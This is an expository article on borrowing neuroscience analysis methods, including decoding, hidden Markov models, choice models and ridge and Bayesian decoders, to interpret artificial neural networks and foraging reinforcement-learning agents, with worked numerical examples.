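# Using neuroscience methods to interpret artificial neural networks: decoding, trajectory reconstruction and related techniques

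## What brain researchers measure and why the methods fit artificial networks

Neuroscience-based interpretability is the study of artificial neural networks using methods that brain researchers developed for animals. Neuroscientists record an animal's behaviour and brain activity, then use statistics to infer what the animal remembers, where it thinks it is and how its neurons compute. Machine learning researchers now run the same analyses on the networks inside game-playing agents and chatbots. They can write down every number in a trained network and still be unable to explain how it arrives at its answers.

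In a typical animal experiment, a rat runs through a maze with fine electrodes in its brain. A camera tracks its position, and the electrodes pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which neurons signal to one another. The experimenter divides the session into short intervals and counts each neuron's spikes in each one. This gives a table with one row per interval and one column per neuron, and a second table records what the animal was doing at the time. Brain scanners give a coarser version of the first table. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen instead of spikes, and its signal averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, according to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024). An artificial network yields a table of the same form, so the same statistical methods can be used with little change.

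### Networks, agents and transformers

An artificial neural network consists of simple computing elements called units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant offset *b*, and passes the sum through a fixed function φ, which might, for example, replace negative numbers with zero. The result is the unit's activation, *a* = φ(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*). Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs score well on some objective. The network state is the list of all the units' activations at one moment. For a network of 512 units, this is a list of 512 numbers, or equivalently a point in 512-dimensional space.

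A recurrent network processes its input one step at a time and carries its state forward: *h*ₜ = φ(*Wh*ₜ₋₁ + *Ux*ₜ + *b*). Here *h*ₜ is the state at time *t*, *x*ₜ is the new input, and *W* and *U* are tables of weights. Everything the network retains of the past must be in *h*ₜ. Because the state has a fixed size, a recurrent network that processes a novel must compress or overwrite information from the early chapters (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*).

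A reinforcement learning agent is a program that acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its weights to collect more of it. An agent with a recurrent network in a simulated maze is a fairly close counterpart of a rat in a real one. Many of these agents are model-free, meaning they learn from reward alone and have no built-in module for predicting the effects of their actions. If a model-free agent has something like a map, training must have produced it.

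Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, work differently. They split text into tokens, words or fragments of words, and give each token a vector. A stack of layers then revises the vectors, using an operation called attention to bring in information from other tokens. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose vector might at first combine sport and animal features, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. Each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Because a transformer has a vector for every token at every layer, a researcher must choose whether to follow activity along the text or up through the layers.

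### Encoding and decoding

An encoding model predicts activity from a variable, such as how many spikes a neuron will fire when a rat is in the north corner. The simplest encoding model is a tuning curve, which plots a neuron's average activity against the variable. A decoding model, or decoder, predicts the variable from the activity, such as the rat's location from the spikes of a hundred neurons. Machine learning researchers call a decoder a probe.

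A tuning curve describes a single neuron, while a decoder pools many neurons and can succeed even where each carries only a little information. A decoder's success shows that the population as a whole contains information about the variable, but it does not show that the animal uses that information, as *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from human vision, where researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it.

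### From motor cortex to linear probes

Around 1970, many neuroscientists hoped to explain perception through single selective cells. They had found neurons that responded to edges at a particular angle, and then some that responded to faces. A few theorists proposed that each familiar object had its own cell, nicknamed a "grandmother cell".

Research on movement led neuroscientists to study populations of neurons. In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos, Andrew Schwartz and Ronald Kettner published recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys that reached for targets in three dimensions. Each neuron fired most for one preferred direction and gradually less for directions further from it, so one neuron's firing rate was not enough to determine the direction of a reach. The researchers drew an arrow for each neuron in its preferred direction, scaled the arrow by the neuron's firing rate, and added up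 the arrows. The sum pointed close to the direction in which the monkey's arm moved.

Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton did something similar for place in 1993. They recorded between 73 and 148 neurons at once from the rat hippocampus, which has many "place cells" that each fire when the animal is in a particular spot. They could estimate the rat's route through its enclosure from the joint firing of these neurons. Five years later, Kechen Zhang and colleagues, including McNaughton, compared reconstruction methods. Methods based on Bayes' rule did best, especially with an added constraint that kept the estimated position from jumping across the enclosure from one moment to the next.

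James Haxby and colleagues applied the idea to brain scans in 2001. They showed people pictures of faces, houses, cats, shoes and other objects. From the spatial pattern of fMRI activity, the researchers could identify the category of the picture, even after discarding the locations that responded most strongly to that category. In 2016 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio applied decoding to the layers of artificial networks. At each layer of an image-recognition network, they trained a separate linear classifier, a decoder that uses only a weighted sum of the activations, to predict what the image showed. They called these classifiers "probes", a name that is still used. The probes were more accurate at deeper layers.

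Hu and colleagues argue that research on artificial vision has followed the same course as neuroscience and repeated some of its mistakes. Researchers found units that detected recognisable objects, and later work showed that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much the network's performance depended on that unit. Neuroscientists had already learned to distinguish between these two properties.

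### Two terms with double meanings

"Hidden state" has different meanings in machine learning and statistics. In a recurrent network, it is the network state *h*ₜ, which is called hidden only because it lies between input and output. Anyone who runs the network can print it. In statistics, a hidden state is an unobserved condition that a model assumes in order to explain the data. For instance, a hidden Markov model of a foraging animal assumes that the animal switches between a few modes, or latent behavioural states, such as searching and fleeing, and that each mode makes some movements more likely than others. The analyst chooses the number of modes and uses the model to infer from the movements which mode the animal was probably in. A researcher who fits this kind of model to a recurrent agent has to handle both kinds of hidden state. At each time step, the network computes, say, 512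 activations, and the statistical model assigns a probability to each mode.

"Trajectory" is just as ambiguous. It can mean a path, the sequence of places an agent visits, and trajectory reconstruction is the attempt to recover this path from the network state. It can also mean an activity trajectory, the curve the network state traces through the space of possible activations. The two need not look alike. When a rat stands still at a junction, for example, its path is a single point, but its activity trajectory may be long.

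### What changes when the subject is a network

Experimenters record only a sample of a brain's neurons. Wilson and McNaughton recorded at most 148 neurons from a structure that contains hundreds of thousands. A neuron's response also varies across repetitions of the same stimulus, so experimenters average over many trials.

A researcher with a network's weights has neither problem. They can save every activation exactly as the network computed it, and run the same input again and get the same numbers, as long as they fix the random seeds and the hardware does its arithmetic in the same order. They can also set any unit to any value, or copy in activations from a different run. The main obstacle is commercial, since the companies with the strongest language models mostly do not release their weights.

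Significance tests in animal research compare an effect with the noise between trials. A deterministic network has no such noise because it responds identically each time it receives the same input, so a thousand runs on one input count as a single observation. The relevant variation comes from different inputs and from retraining the network from different random starts. However many time steps a study records from one trained network, the sample size is still one, as it would be for a single animal.

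The network also has no anatomy to guide researchers. A neuroscientist who finds a strange signal in a rat's hippocampus knows roughly which regions feed into the hippocampus, what types of cell it contains and what happens to other rats when that region is damaged. The units in an ordinary fully connected layer start out interchangeable, because rearranging them along with their connections doesn't change the function the network computes. Unit 212 in one training run therefore has no natural counterpart in the next. Rats also evolved to find food and avoid predators, which gives researchers some idea of what a rat's brain must keep track of. Artificial networks have little innate behaviour to provide similar clues.

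A researcher studying an artificial network knows its architecture, its training objective and every one of its weights, but it is unclear how much that knowledge helps. Keller and Eisenmann go through the three levels at which the vision scientist David Marr proposed to explain any information-processing system: the problem it solves, the procedure it follows and the hardware that runs the procedure. People specified a language model's objective, wrote its software and built its chips, yet they still fail to predict many of the abilities that emerge. They lack a description of the learned procedure that is more useful than a long series of matrix multiplications.

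An opinion piece listed on the *Machine learning* page of The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, objects to calling artificial networks "model organisms". It argues that biologists can generalise from one species to another partly because the species share an evolutionary history, which artificial networks lack. The objection seems sound when researchers use networks to learn about brains, but it has much less force when they want to understand the network itself.

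### Circuits or populations

Brain researchers have long disagreed about how to explain neural systems, and interpretability researchers have inherited the disagreement. Those who take the Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explain a behaviour by tracing which neurons connect to which and what each contributes. On the Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, the individual neuron matters less than the joint state of many. *Understanding Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought from the Hopfieldian View* (2024) describes cognition on this second view as movement within representation spaces and transformation between them.

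The population view depends on the observation that the joint activity of many neurons tends to vary along fewer dimensions than there are neurons. If a hundred neurons all follow the same two underlying quantities, their joint activity stays on a two-dimensional surface within the hundred-dimensional space of possible activity. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes the brain's state as moving over time through such a lower-dimensional space, with each neuron giving a partial reading of where the state is. Studies of motor cortex first popularized this view, and devices that record many single neurons at once spread it further.

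Inspecting neurons one by one will not be illuminating if a network stores its information in directions that combine several neurons, as *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out. Suppose that an agent's distance from a wall equals the difference between two units' activations, and that both activations also rise with the agent's speed. Either unit's activation, plotted alone against distance, would show only a weak, noisy trend, but subtracting one activation from the other gives the distance exactly. Real systems show this kind of mixing. Hu and colleagues report that researchers could still decode task variables from prefrontal cortex after excluding the individually selective neurons. *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025) notes that language models have many "polysemantic" units, which respond to several unrelated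 concepts.

Both views have active research programmes in AI. In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, Shou and Guan (2026) class circuit analysis, which traces a computation from component to component, as Sherringtonian, and representation engineering, which looks for directions in the network state that correspond to concepts, as Hopfieldian. They use representation engineering to study jealousy in eight language models. They had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, generate pairs of short scenarios that differed in one factor, such as whether a rival had done better than the protagonist, and took the difference in average activity between the two versions as the direction for that factor. As a control, they repeated the procedure for whether the story took place on a Tuesday or a Thursday, which should have no bearing on jealousy.

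The evidence does not consistently favour one level of analysis. Some single units matter, since researchers have changed a network's behaviour by manipulating units with a recognisable meaning. But Hu and colleagues cite work on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activity down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. When several autoencoders are trained on the same model, their individual features may differ, while the subspaces those features span recur. Circuit-level descriptions can be stable too. In language models, the same algorithm has persisted through training while the components that carried it out changed. Hu and colleagues advise treating the choice of neuron, circuit or population as a hypothesis and testing it against the neighbouring levels, which seems right, although doing so thoroughly is impractical for most studies.

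### How much the two fields now exchange

In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), the computational neuroscientist Renato Duarte analyzed citations to study how the two fields influence each other. Duarte found that the connection is real and growing, but narrow. Most of what neuroscience takes from AI is tools, and much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte writes that the mechanisms behind AI's recent achievements owe surprisingly little to neuroscience.

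Sparse autoencoders are an example of the complicated exchange of tools between neuroscience and machine learning. *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ba, 2025) describes a network of this type that a Harvard group built for brain recordings. It separated the activity of dopamine neurons into one part that tracks an event's value and another that tracks how much the event stands out. The same kind of tool later became popular for breaking down the activity of language models.

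Two replies to Duarte in The Transmitter argue that the analysis understates the influence of neuroscience. One points to the rising absolute number of AI papers that draw on the brain. The other proposes tracing the people who carried ideas between the fields, because citations may miss them. The literature on recurrent networks supports the second suggestion. Hu and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by David Sussillo and Omri Barak both in their account of how neuroscientists came to study the dynamics of neural populations and in their list of AI interpretability methods.

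## Classifying an agent's behaviour and modelling its choices

Some methods from animal research use only a record of what the agent did, such as where it went, which way it turned and what it chose. They need no access to the network's activations. A researcher can use this record to infer which mode of behaviour the agent was probably in, or what its choices depended on.

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) argue that reward alone is a poor guide to what an agent has learned. An agent that scores well at the video game Pong must be able to return the ball. Harder environments allow many strategies that earn a decent reward, so two agents with the same score may behave quite differently. Studying behaviour early also helps researchers interpret a network's activity, because they can relate it to what the agent was doing at the time, such as searching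 or fleeing. Simmons-Edler and colleagues tested their methods on recurrent networks and suggest transformers as a next step.

### Hidden Markov models

A tracking collar records where an animal went but not what it was doing. To infer the latter, ecologists often fit a hidden Markov model to the track. The model has three parts:

- the initial probability δᵢ that the sequence starts in state *i*
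- the transition probability γᵢⱼ of going from state *i* to state *j* at the next time step
- the emission probability *f*ᵢ(*x*) of observing *x* while in state *i*

The next state depends only on the current state, and each observation depends only on the state at that moment.

For example, in *Uncovering ecological state dynamics with hidden Markov models*, McClintock, Langrock and colleagues (2020) fitted a two-state model to the number of feeding lunges a blue whale made in each of 53 consecutive dives, searching for the parameter values that made the observed counts most probable. The whale averaged 0.05 lunges per dive in one state and 2.82 in the other, which they called "low" and "high" feeding activity. From one dive to the next, the whale stayed in the low state with probability 0.88 and in the high state with probability 0.64. It started in the low state with probability 0.75.

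The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable sequence of states. Checking every sequence is not feasible, since two states and 53 dives allow 2⁵³ of them, or about nine quadrillion. The algorithm instead goes forward one dive at a time and keeps only the best sequence ending in each state:

*v*₁(*j*) = δⱼ · *f*ⱼ(*x*₁)

*v*ₜ(*j*) = *f*ⱼ(*x*ₜ) · maxᵢ [*v*ₜ₋₁(*i*) · γᵢⱼ]

Here *v*ₜ(*j*) is the joint probability of the observations up to time *t* and the best sequence of states that ends in *j*. At each step the algorithm also stores the previous state *i* that gave the maximum. After the last dive, it takes the state with the largest *v* and follows the stored states back to the start.

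Suppose the whale makes 0, 1 and 0 lunges in three dives. With the fitted values, the recursion gives:

| Dive | Lunges | Best sequence ending in "low" | Best sequence ending in "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | low (0.713) | high (0.015) |
| 2 | 1 | low, low (0.0299) | low, high (0.0144) |
| 3 | 0 | low, low, low (0.0250) | low, high, high (0.0005) |

The algorithm labels all three dives "low". The second dive's single lunge is about 3.5 times as probable in the high state, but a one-dive visit to that state would require two unlikely switches. A related method, the forward-backward algorithm, gives the probability of each state at each time, which is more useful for judging how certain a label is.

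For moving animals, the observations are usually the distance between successive positions and the angle of each turn. A state with short steps and frequent turns might correspond to searching for food in one place, and a state with long, straight steps to travelling. The model makes the odd assumption that the chance of leaving a state never depends on how long the animal has been in it, so the most likely length of any bout is a single time step. Extended versions relax this assumption.

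### Choosing the number of states

Adding states can only improve the fit to the data already collected, so analysts often choose the number of states with a criterion that penalises extra parameters. Two common criteria are AIC = −2 log *L* + 2*p* and BIC = −2 log *L* + *p* log *T*, where *L* is the probability of the data under the fitted model, *p* is the number of parameters and *T* is the number of observations. Analysts select the model with the lowest value on the criterion they use.

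AIC and BIC both tend to select too many states when the model's other assumptions are slightly wrong. In *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) simulated data from exactly two states. With all the assumptions correct, BIC chose two states in all 100 runs, but AIC did so in only 37. They then violated one assumption at a time. When they added large errors to 0.5% of the observations, BIC chose three states in 70 of 100 runs, and AIC never chose two. When one state produced extreme values more often than the fitted model allowed for, BIC chose three states every time. The extra states captured variation that the model could not otherwise fit.

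Pohle and colleagues doubt that any formal criterion will reliably select a sensible number of hidden states, and advise analysts to also consider the aim of the study and expert knowledge. *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models* (2024) proposes a two-penalty criterion, which did better than AIC and BIC when the model was misspecified.

Expert knowledge is harder to get for artificial agents. A biologist has good reason to think that a muskox rests, forages and travels, but there may be no comparable reason to think that a trained network has distinct modes. A three-state model will divide the network's behaviour into three states regardless.

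### Choice models and the strategies of mice

A generalized linear model of choices predicts a decision from a weighted sum of facts about the situation. When there are two options, researchers usually use the logistic form:

P(*y* = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)))

Here *y* = 1 means the subject chose a particular option, the *x*'s are the facts that might matter, the *w*'s are their weights and *b* is a constant bias. Raising *x*₁ by one unit multiplies the odds of choosing the option by exp(*w*₁), so a weight of zero means the fact makes no difference.

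Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, combined this model with a hidden Markov model by giving each hidden state its own set of weights. They wanted to explain why trained mice make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. In rodent experiments, such "lapses" can make up 10–20% of trials. The standard account treats them as independent events, with the mouse having the same chance of not paying attention on every trial.

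The data came from 37 mice that saw a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to indicate the side. The model's inputs were the strength and side of the pattern, a constant bias, the mouse's previous choice and the side of the previous pattern. Ashwood and colleagues compared models with different numbers of states by how well they predicted choices they had not been fitted to, which guards against overfitting. The three-state model did much better than the one-state model. In most mice, one state was "engaged", with choices that depended heavily on the pattern, and the other two were biased, one to the left and one to the right. One example mouse was right on 90% of trials when engaged, but on only about 60% in either biased state. The median mouse was engaged 69% of the time, and the states typically lasted for a dozen trials or more, so the errors came in runs.

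The fit still improved slightly with four and five states, but Ashwood and colleagues chose three because the result was simpler to interpret. The number of states is therefore partly a matter of judgement.

They further tested whether the states were real, since a mouse's engagement might drift gradually rather than switch between distinct states. They compared the three-state model with one whose weights drift smoothly from trial to trial, and the three-state model predicted held-out choices better for all 37 mice. Response times, which they had not used to fit the model, also differed between the engaged and biased states in every mouse. Further support comes from research, cited in *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making*, that found mice rely on distinct neural circuits in different states.

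### ForageWorld

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) used both clustering and choice models on artificial agents in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, the conference paper behind the 2026 article of the same title. They built a survival game called ForageWorld by modifying Craftax, a test environment for reinforcement learning. The arena is a 96 by 96 grid with a new layout in every episode, and the agent sees only the 9 by 11 cells around it. It eats cows, which become scarce where it has been eating, and drinks from lakes that never run dry. Predators chase it when they see it. The agent also has to sleep, and it cannot move while asleep.

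The reward at each step is 0.1 × (1 + *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄). The four *s* terms stand for health, food, drink and energy. Each is +1 when its quantity is above 5, about half the maximum, and −1 when it is below. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the agent receives positive reward only when all four quantities are above the threshold, but their formula would still give 0.1 per step to an agent with two of the four below it. Either way, eating more than it needs earns the agent no extra reward.

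The agent is a recurrent network with 512 units, which the researchers trained for 3 billion time steps. They class it as model-free, but as well as training it on reward, they trained it to output its position relative to its starting point, with a penalty for errors.

In a new arena, trained agents first made a series of loops out from the starting point and back, each covering new ground. They then moved mostly between food patches they had already found, with some further exploration. Agents without a recurrent network got stuck circling small areas and died much sooner, so memory matters. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that ants and bees make similar loops when they search, but this comparison is qualitative, based on how the paths look.

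The researchers also tracked behaviour during training. Early on, agents stayed near the starting point, a strategy the researchers call "fishing". After about 20,000 training iterations, the agents abruptly began to travel further and make more tools. The timing may be partly due to pruning, because the paper's baseline settings schedule the removal of most of the network's weights at step 20,000.

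Some differences between agents were not visible in their reward curves. One variant of the agent could see only the cells in front of it. It began exploring far from its starting point earlier in training and often searched small areas more densely, but its final performance barely reflected these differences.

### Three movement modes

Simmons-Edler and colleagues looked for latent behavioural states in each agent's step sizes and turning angles, measured over a moving window of seven time steps. They clustered these measurements with *bayesmove*, a package for animal tracking data. The package offers two Bayesian methods. One assigns a state to each observation, and the other cuts the track into segments and then groups the segments into states. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite the paper on the second method.

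The researchers identified three states, which correspond to short-, medium- and long-range movement. The short-range state tended to occur near food and while the agent was eating. The medium-range state often occurred when predators were present. To find out what preceded a change of state, they fitted decision trees, which repeatedly split the data on whichever variable best predicts the outcome. Food level, nearby predators, nearby cows and the error in the agent's estimate of its position were among the best predictors.

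The analyst chooses the names for such states. The algorithm only grouped similar movements, using step sizes and angles. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cautiously suggest that the medium-range state reflects "evasive or scanning behavior". In *Neural mechanisms of planning and memory in dynamic foraging agents*, a conference abstract on related agents, Badman, Simmons-Edler and colleagues go further and link those agents' states to "predator evasion strategies". Agents might move in the same way near predators for reasons other than evasion. Predators appear near food patches, for instance, so an agent approaching or leaving a patch would often have one in view.

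A separate experiment is better evidence for evasion. The researchers trained agents that could not damage predators, and these survived about as long as the others and moved in similar ways. Fighting therefore contributed little to survival, so the agents probably survived by avoiding predators. This doesn't show that they have a distinct mode for avoidance. A comparison with a smoothly drifting model, like the one Ashwood and colleagues made, would help test that, as would running the same clustering on a simulated agent known to have only one mode.

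### Which patch to revisit

Simmons-Edler and colleagues used a logistic model to study which food patches agents returned to. They defined the moment of choice as 50 time steps before the agent ate at a patch, and used the agent's history with a given patch to predict whether it had chosen that patch. The data covered 7,978 revisit decisions by five agents.

| Property of the patch | Coefficient | *p*-value |
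|---|---|---|
| Recency of last visit | −0.598 | < 0.001 |
| Number of cows seen | 0.531 | < 0.001 |
| Error in the agent's position estimate | 0.095 | < 0.001 |
| Rate of predator encounters | −0.093 | 0.001 |
| Rate of eating | −0.080 | 0.008 |
| Dwell time | −0.064 | 0.032 |
| Rate of drinking | 0.007 | 0.809 |

The agents' choices depended mainly on two variables. Agents preferred patches where they had seen many cows and patches they had visited recently. The researchers interpret the negative coefficient for recency as a preference for recently visited patches, so the variable presumably measures the time since the last visit. If the other variables stay the same, each additional unit of recency multiplies the odds of choosing the patch by exp(−0.598), or about 0.55.

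The paper is inconsistent about dwell time, the time an agent had previously spent at a patch. According to a figure caption, agents had a mild preference for longer dwell times, but the coefficient is negative, which would mean a preference for shorter ones. Unless the variable is coded in reverse, either the caption or the sign of the coefficient is wrong. The effect is small, and its *p*-value is probably too low because the calculation treats successive decisions by the same agent as independent after allowing for average differences between agents.

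The model as a whole predicts choices only weakly. Its Cox–Snell pseudo-R², which measures improvement over a model with no explanatory variables, is 0.12. The maximum is 0.75 if chosen and rejected patches were equally common in the data, as the reported figures imply. This means the model gave the actual outcomes an average probability (geometric mean) of about 0.53, compared with 0.50 for a coin flip. With thousands of observations, even a weak influence can be highly statistically significant.

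Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) conclude that the agent tracks relevant facts over hundreds or thousands of time steps rather than wandering randomly from patch to patch. The regression alone doesn't establish this, because it has no variable for the distance to each patch, and a recently visited patch will usually be close by. An agent that wandered without any memory would also tend to end up back at nearby patches, and at patches where there are many cows to encounter. Fitting the same regression to the agents without a recurrent network could test this. Those agents don't survive for long, which is stronger evidence that memory guides foraging, but it doesn't show what the agents with a recurrent network remember.

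### Comparing agents with an optimal forager

Researchers can also compare an agent's choices with the best possible ones, when those can be calculated. A classic example is deciding when to leave a food patch that is running out. Under the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, a forager should leave when the patch's current rate of gain falls below the average rate for the environment, including travel time.

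Suppose that successive steps in a patch yield 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units of food, and that it takes 5 steps to reach a fresh patch:

| Steps in patch | Gain on the last step | Total gain | Total time with travel | Gain per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 7 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 24 | 8 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 28 | 9 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2 | 30 | 10 | 3.0 |

The forager does best to leave after the fourth step, averaging 28/9, or about 3.1 per step. A fifth step would add only 2, which is less than the average it could get by moving on. If the journey took 15 steps instead, the fifth step would be worthwhile because it would raise the average slightly, from 28/19 to 30/20. Foragers should therefore stay longer when patches are further apart, as many animals do.

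*Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022) tested whether artificial agents come close to this optimum. The researchers put agents with recurrent networks in a simulated three-dimensional field with two patches. The reward for being in a patch shrank by about 1% with each step, and entering one patch restored the other. The patches darkened as the reward shrank, so the agents could see how much was left. The researchers trained 12 agents and tested them with the patches 6, 8, 10 and 12 metres apart.

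For each additional metre between the patches, the agents stayed 9.6 steps longer on average. They left 15.8 steps later than the theorem prescribes. Much of this delay arose because the training algorithm discounted future rewards, so food at the end of a journey counted for less than food available now. When Wispinski and colleagues recalculated the best leaving time with each agent's discount rate, the average difference fell to 0.9 steps, with a standard error of 2.8. People and other animals also tend to stay too long in computerised foraging tasks, and allowing for discounting or for their attitude to risk reduces the gap.

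"Optimal" has a narrow meaning here. The agents left slightly too early or too late at particular distances, but these errors largely cancelled out in the average. The calculation also used the reward rate each agent actually achieved, so an agent that wasted time between patches, and so had a lower average rate, could still count as leaving on time.

### Different mechanisms behind the same choices

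Even a close match to the optimum doesn't reveal how an agent decides when to leave. It might compare the current patch with a running average of its rewards, or it might have learned to leave when the patch reaches a certain shade of grey. If the patches were always the same distance apart, the two rules could produce identical behaviour. Wispinski and colleagues varied the distance, and the agents stayed longer when the patches were farther apart, which rules out a single fixed shade. But an agent that chose its shade based on the length of its last journey would still fit the results.

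They also compared unit activity in one of their agents with earlier recordings from the cingulate cortex of foraging monkeys. In the monkeys, activity rises while the animal is in a patch and reaches a threshold around the time it leaves. When travel times are longer, the activity rises more slowly and the distance to the threshold is greater. Some of the agent's units showed a similar rise. In the unit they analysed, the distance to the threshold increased when the patches were further apart, but the slope did not change significantly. The agent and the monkeys may therefore adapt their leaving times through partly different mechanisms.

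More detailed behavioural data can sometimes separate competing explanations. Ashwood and colleagues constructed a case in which random lapses and three long-lasting strategies give indistinguishable curves of choice against stimulus strength. The order of the trials distinguishes the two explanations, because only lasting strategies produce runs of errors. In other cases, two accounts fit the choices about equally well. *Diurnal rhythms of choice*, a study of rats, compared the logistic model with one in which evidence builds up over time until it triggers a decision. When the researchers combined each with a hidden Markov model, the two identified similar states and predicted choices with comparable accuracy.

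Planning is especially hard to detect from behaviour. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that an agent heading towards food could be following a planned route, deciding where to go from moment to moment using memory, or applying a simple rule of thumb. All three might produce the same path, so the researchers also tried to decode the agent's future positions from its network state.

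## Decoding a variable from a network's activity

An agent's movements may not show whether it remembers where it started, but the state of its network might. To check, researchers can run the network and save its state at every time step, along with the true value of a variable such as the agent's distance from its starting point. They then use part of this record to fit a decoder that predicts the variable from the network's state, and score its predictions on the rest. Fitting the decoder usually takes seconds, but working out what a good score means is much harder.

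### Splitting the data

Researchers test a decoder on data it wasn't trained on because it may have learned accidental features of its training data. The simplest split assigns each time step at random to the training set or the test set, but this doesn't work for recordings made over time. An agent that moves one cell per step is in almost the same place at steps 100 and 101, and its network state has usually changed little. If step 100 is in the training set and step 101 is in the test set, a decoder could match the test state to the most similar training state, copy that state's label and be off by only one cell, even though it might fail completely in a new episode.

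Samples from the same episode of an artificial agent's activity can resemble each other, so researchers usually put whole episodes in either the training set or the test set. The same problem arises in brain research. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, note that fMRI patterns from adjacent trials, or from the same scanning run, can be more alike than they should be. In a study of mice waiting at a goal, *Intrinsic cellular persistent firing sustains hippocampal spatial representations during working memory* decoded position in a 12-second window around each arrival and estimated the neurons' tuning curves only from data outside that window. Overlapping windows need particular care. In *Efficient neural decoding of self-location with a deep recurrent network*, each window overlapped the next by half, so neighbouring windows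 contained some of the same spikes. The study held out a tenth of the data for testing in each round.

Slow changes can also make decoding results misleading, because two unrelated quantities that both drift over an episode will often be correlated by chance. Shuffling the labels across time steps destroys their drift, so it gives a baseline that is too easy to beat. A fairer baseline pairs the activity from one episode with the labels from another, which leaves both series smooth but breaks the link between them.

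### Ridge regression

For a continuous variable, the standard decoder is a weighted sum of activations, *b* + *w* · *h*ₜ, where *h*ₜ is the network state at time *t*. Ridge regression chooses the weights *w* and the offset *b* that minimise

Σₜ (*y*ₜ − *b* − *w* · *h*ₜ)² + λ‖*w*‖²

Here *y*ₜ is the true value of the variable and ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises large weights, with λ setting the balance. If *H* is the table of states with one row per time step, and the researcher has subtracted the mean from *y* and from each column of *H*, the solution is

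*w* = (*H*ᵀ*H* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *H*ᵀ*y*

where *I* is the identity matrix. With a single unit this reduces to *w* = Σ*hy* / (Σ*h*² + λ). Suppose the unit's activations are −1, 0 and 1 when the variable is −2, 0 and 2. Without a penalty, the weight is 4/2 = 2, which fits perfectly. With λ = 2, it shrinks to 4/4 = 1.

The penalty helps because a network may have hundreds of units with overlapping activity. If there are fewer time steps than units, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data equally well, and ridge regression picks one with small weights. It shrinks the decoder most along directions in which activity varies little, so it can miss a variable that the network stores in a faint signal. When two units carry identical signals, it divides the weight equally between them, so the size of a unit's weight is a poor measure of its importance. Researchers choose λ using only the training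 data, usually by setting aside part of it.

A common score for decoding a continuous variable is *R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)², where *y* is the true value, *ŷ* is the prediction and *ȳ* is the mean of the true values. A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always guesses the mean scores 0. On test data, a decoder can do worse than guessing the mean and score below 0. For categories, researchers typically use a linear classifier and report the percentage it gets right.

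### Bayesian decoding of spike counts

The Bayesian decoder starts from an encoding model. Each neuron *i* has a tuning curve *f*ᵢ(*x*), its average firing rate when the animal is at place *x*. The usual assumption is that the number of spikes *n*ᵢ in a window of *T* seconds follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random independent events:

P(*n*ᵢ | *x*) = (*T* *f*ᵢ(*x*))^*n*ᵢ · exp(−*T* *f*ᵢ(*x*)) / *n*ᵢ!

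If the neurons fire independently of one another at a given place, the probability of all the counts together is the product of these terms. Bayes' rule multiplies this product by P(*x*), the prior probability of each place. After dropping the factors that are the same everywhere, this leaves

P(*x* | *n*) ∝ P(*x*) · ∏ᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*)^*n*ᵢ · exp(−*T* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*))

*Mouse Visual Cortex Is Modulated by Distance Traveled and by Theta Oscillations* used this formula with 250-millisecond windows to decode a mouse's position from its hippocampus and from its visual cortex.

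Suppose there are two places and two cells. The first cell fires at 10 Hz (spikes per second) in place A and 2 Hz in place B, and the second fires at 2 Hz in A and 10 Hz in B. In half a second, the first cell fires four spikes and the second fires one. With equal priors:

| | Place A | Place B |
|---|---|---|
| First cell, four spikes | 10⁴ = 10,000 | 2⁴ = 16 |
| Second cell, one spike | 2 | 10 |
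| Exponential factor | exp(−0.5 × 12) | exp(−0.5 × 12) |
| Product | 20,000 × exp(−6) | 160 × exp(−6) |

The odds for A are 20,000 to 160, or 125 to 1, a probability of about 99.2%. Each spike from the first cell multiplies the odds for A by five, and each spike from the second divides them by five, so the odds come to 5³, or 125. If the animal spent nine times as long in B as in A, a prior based on that history would reduce the odds to about 14 to 1.

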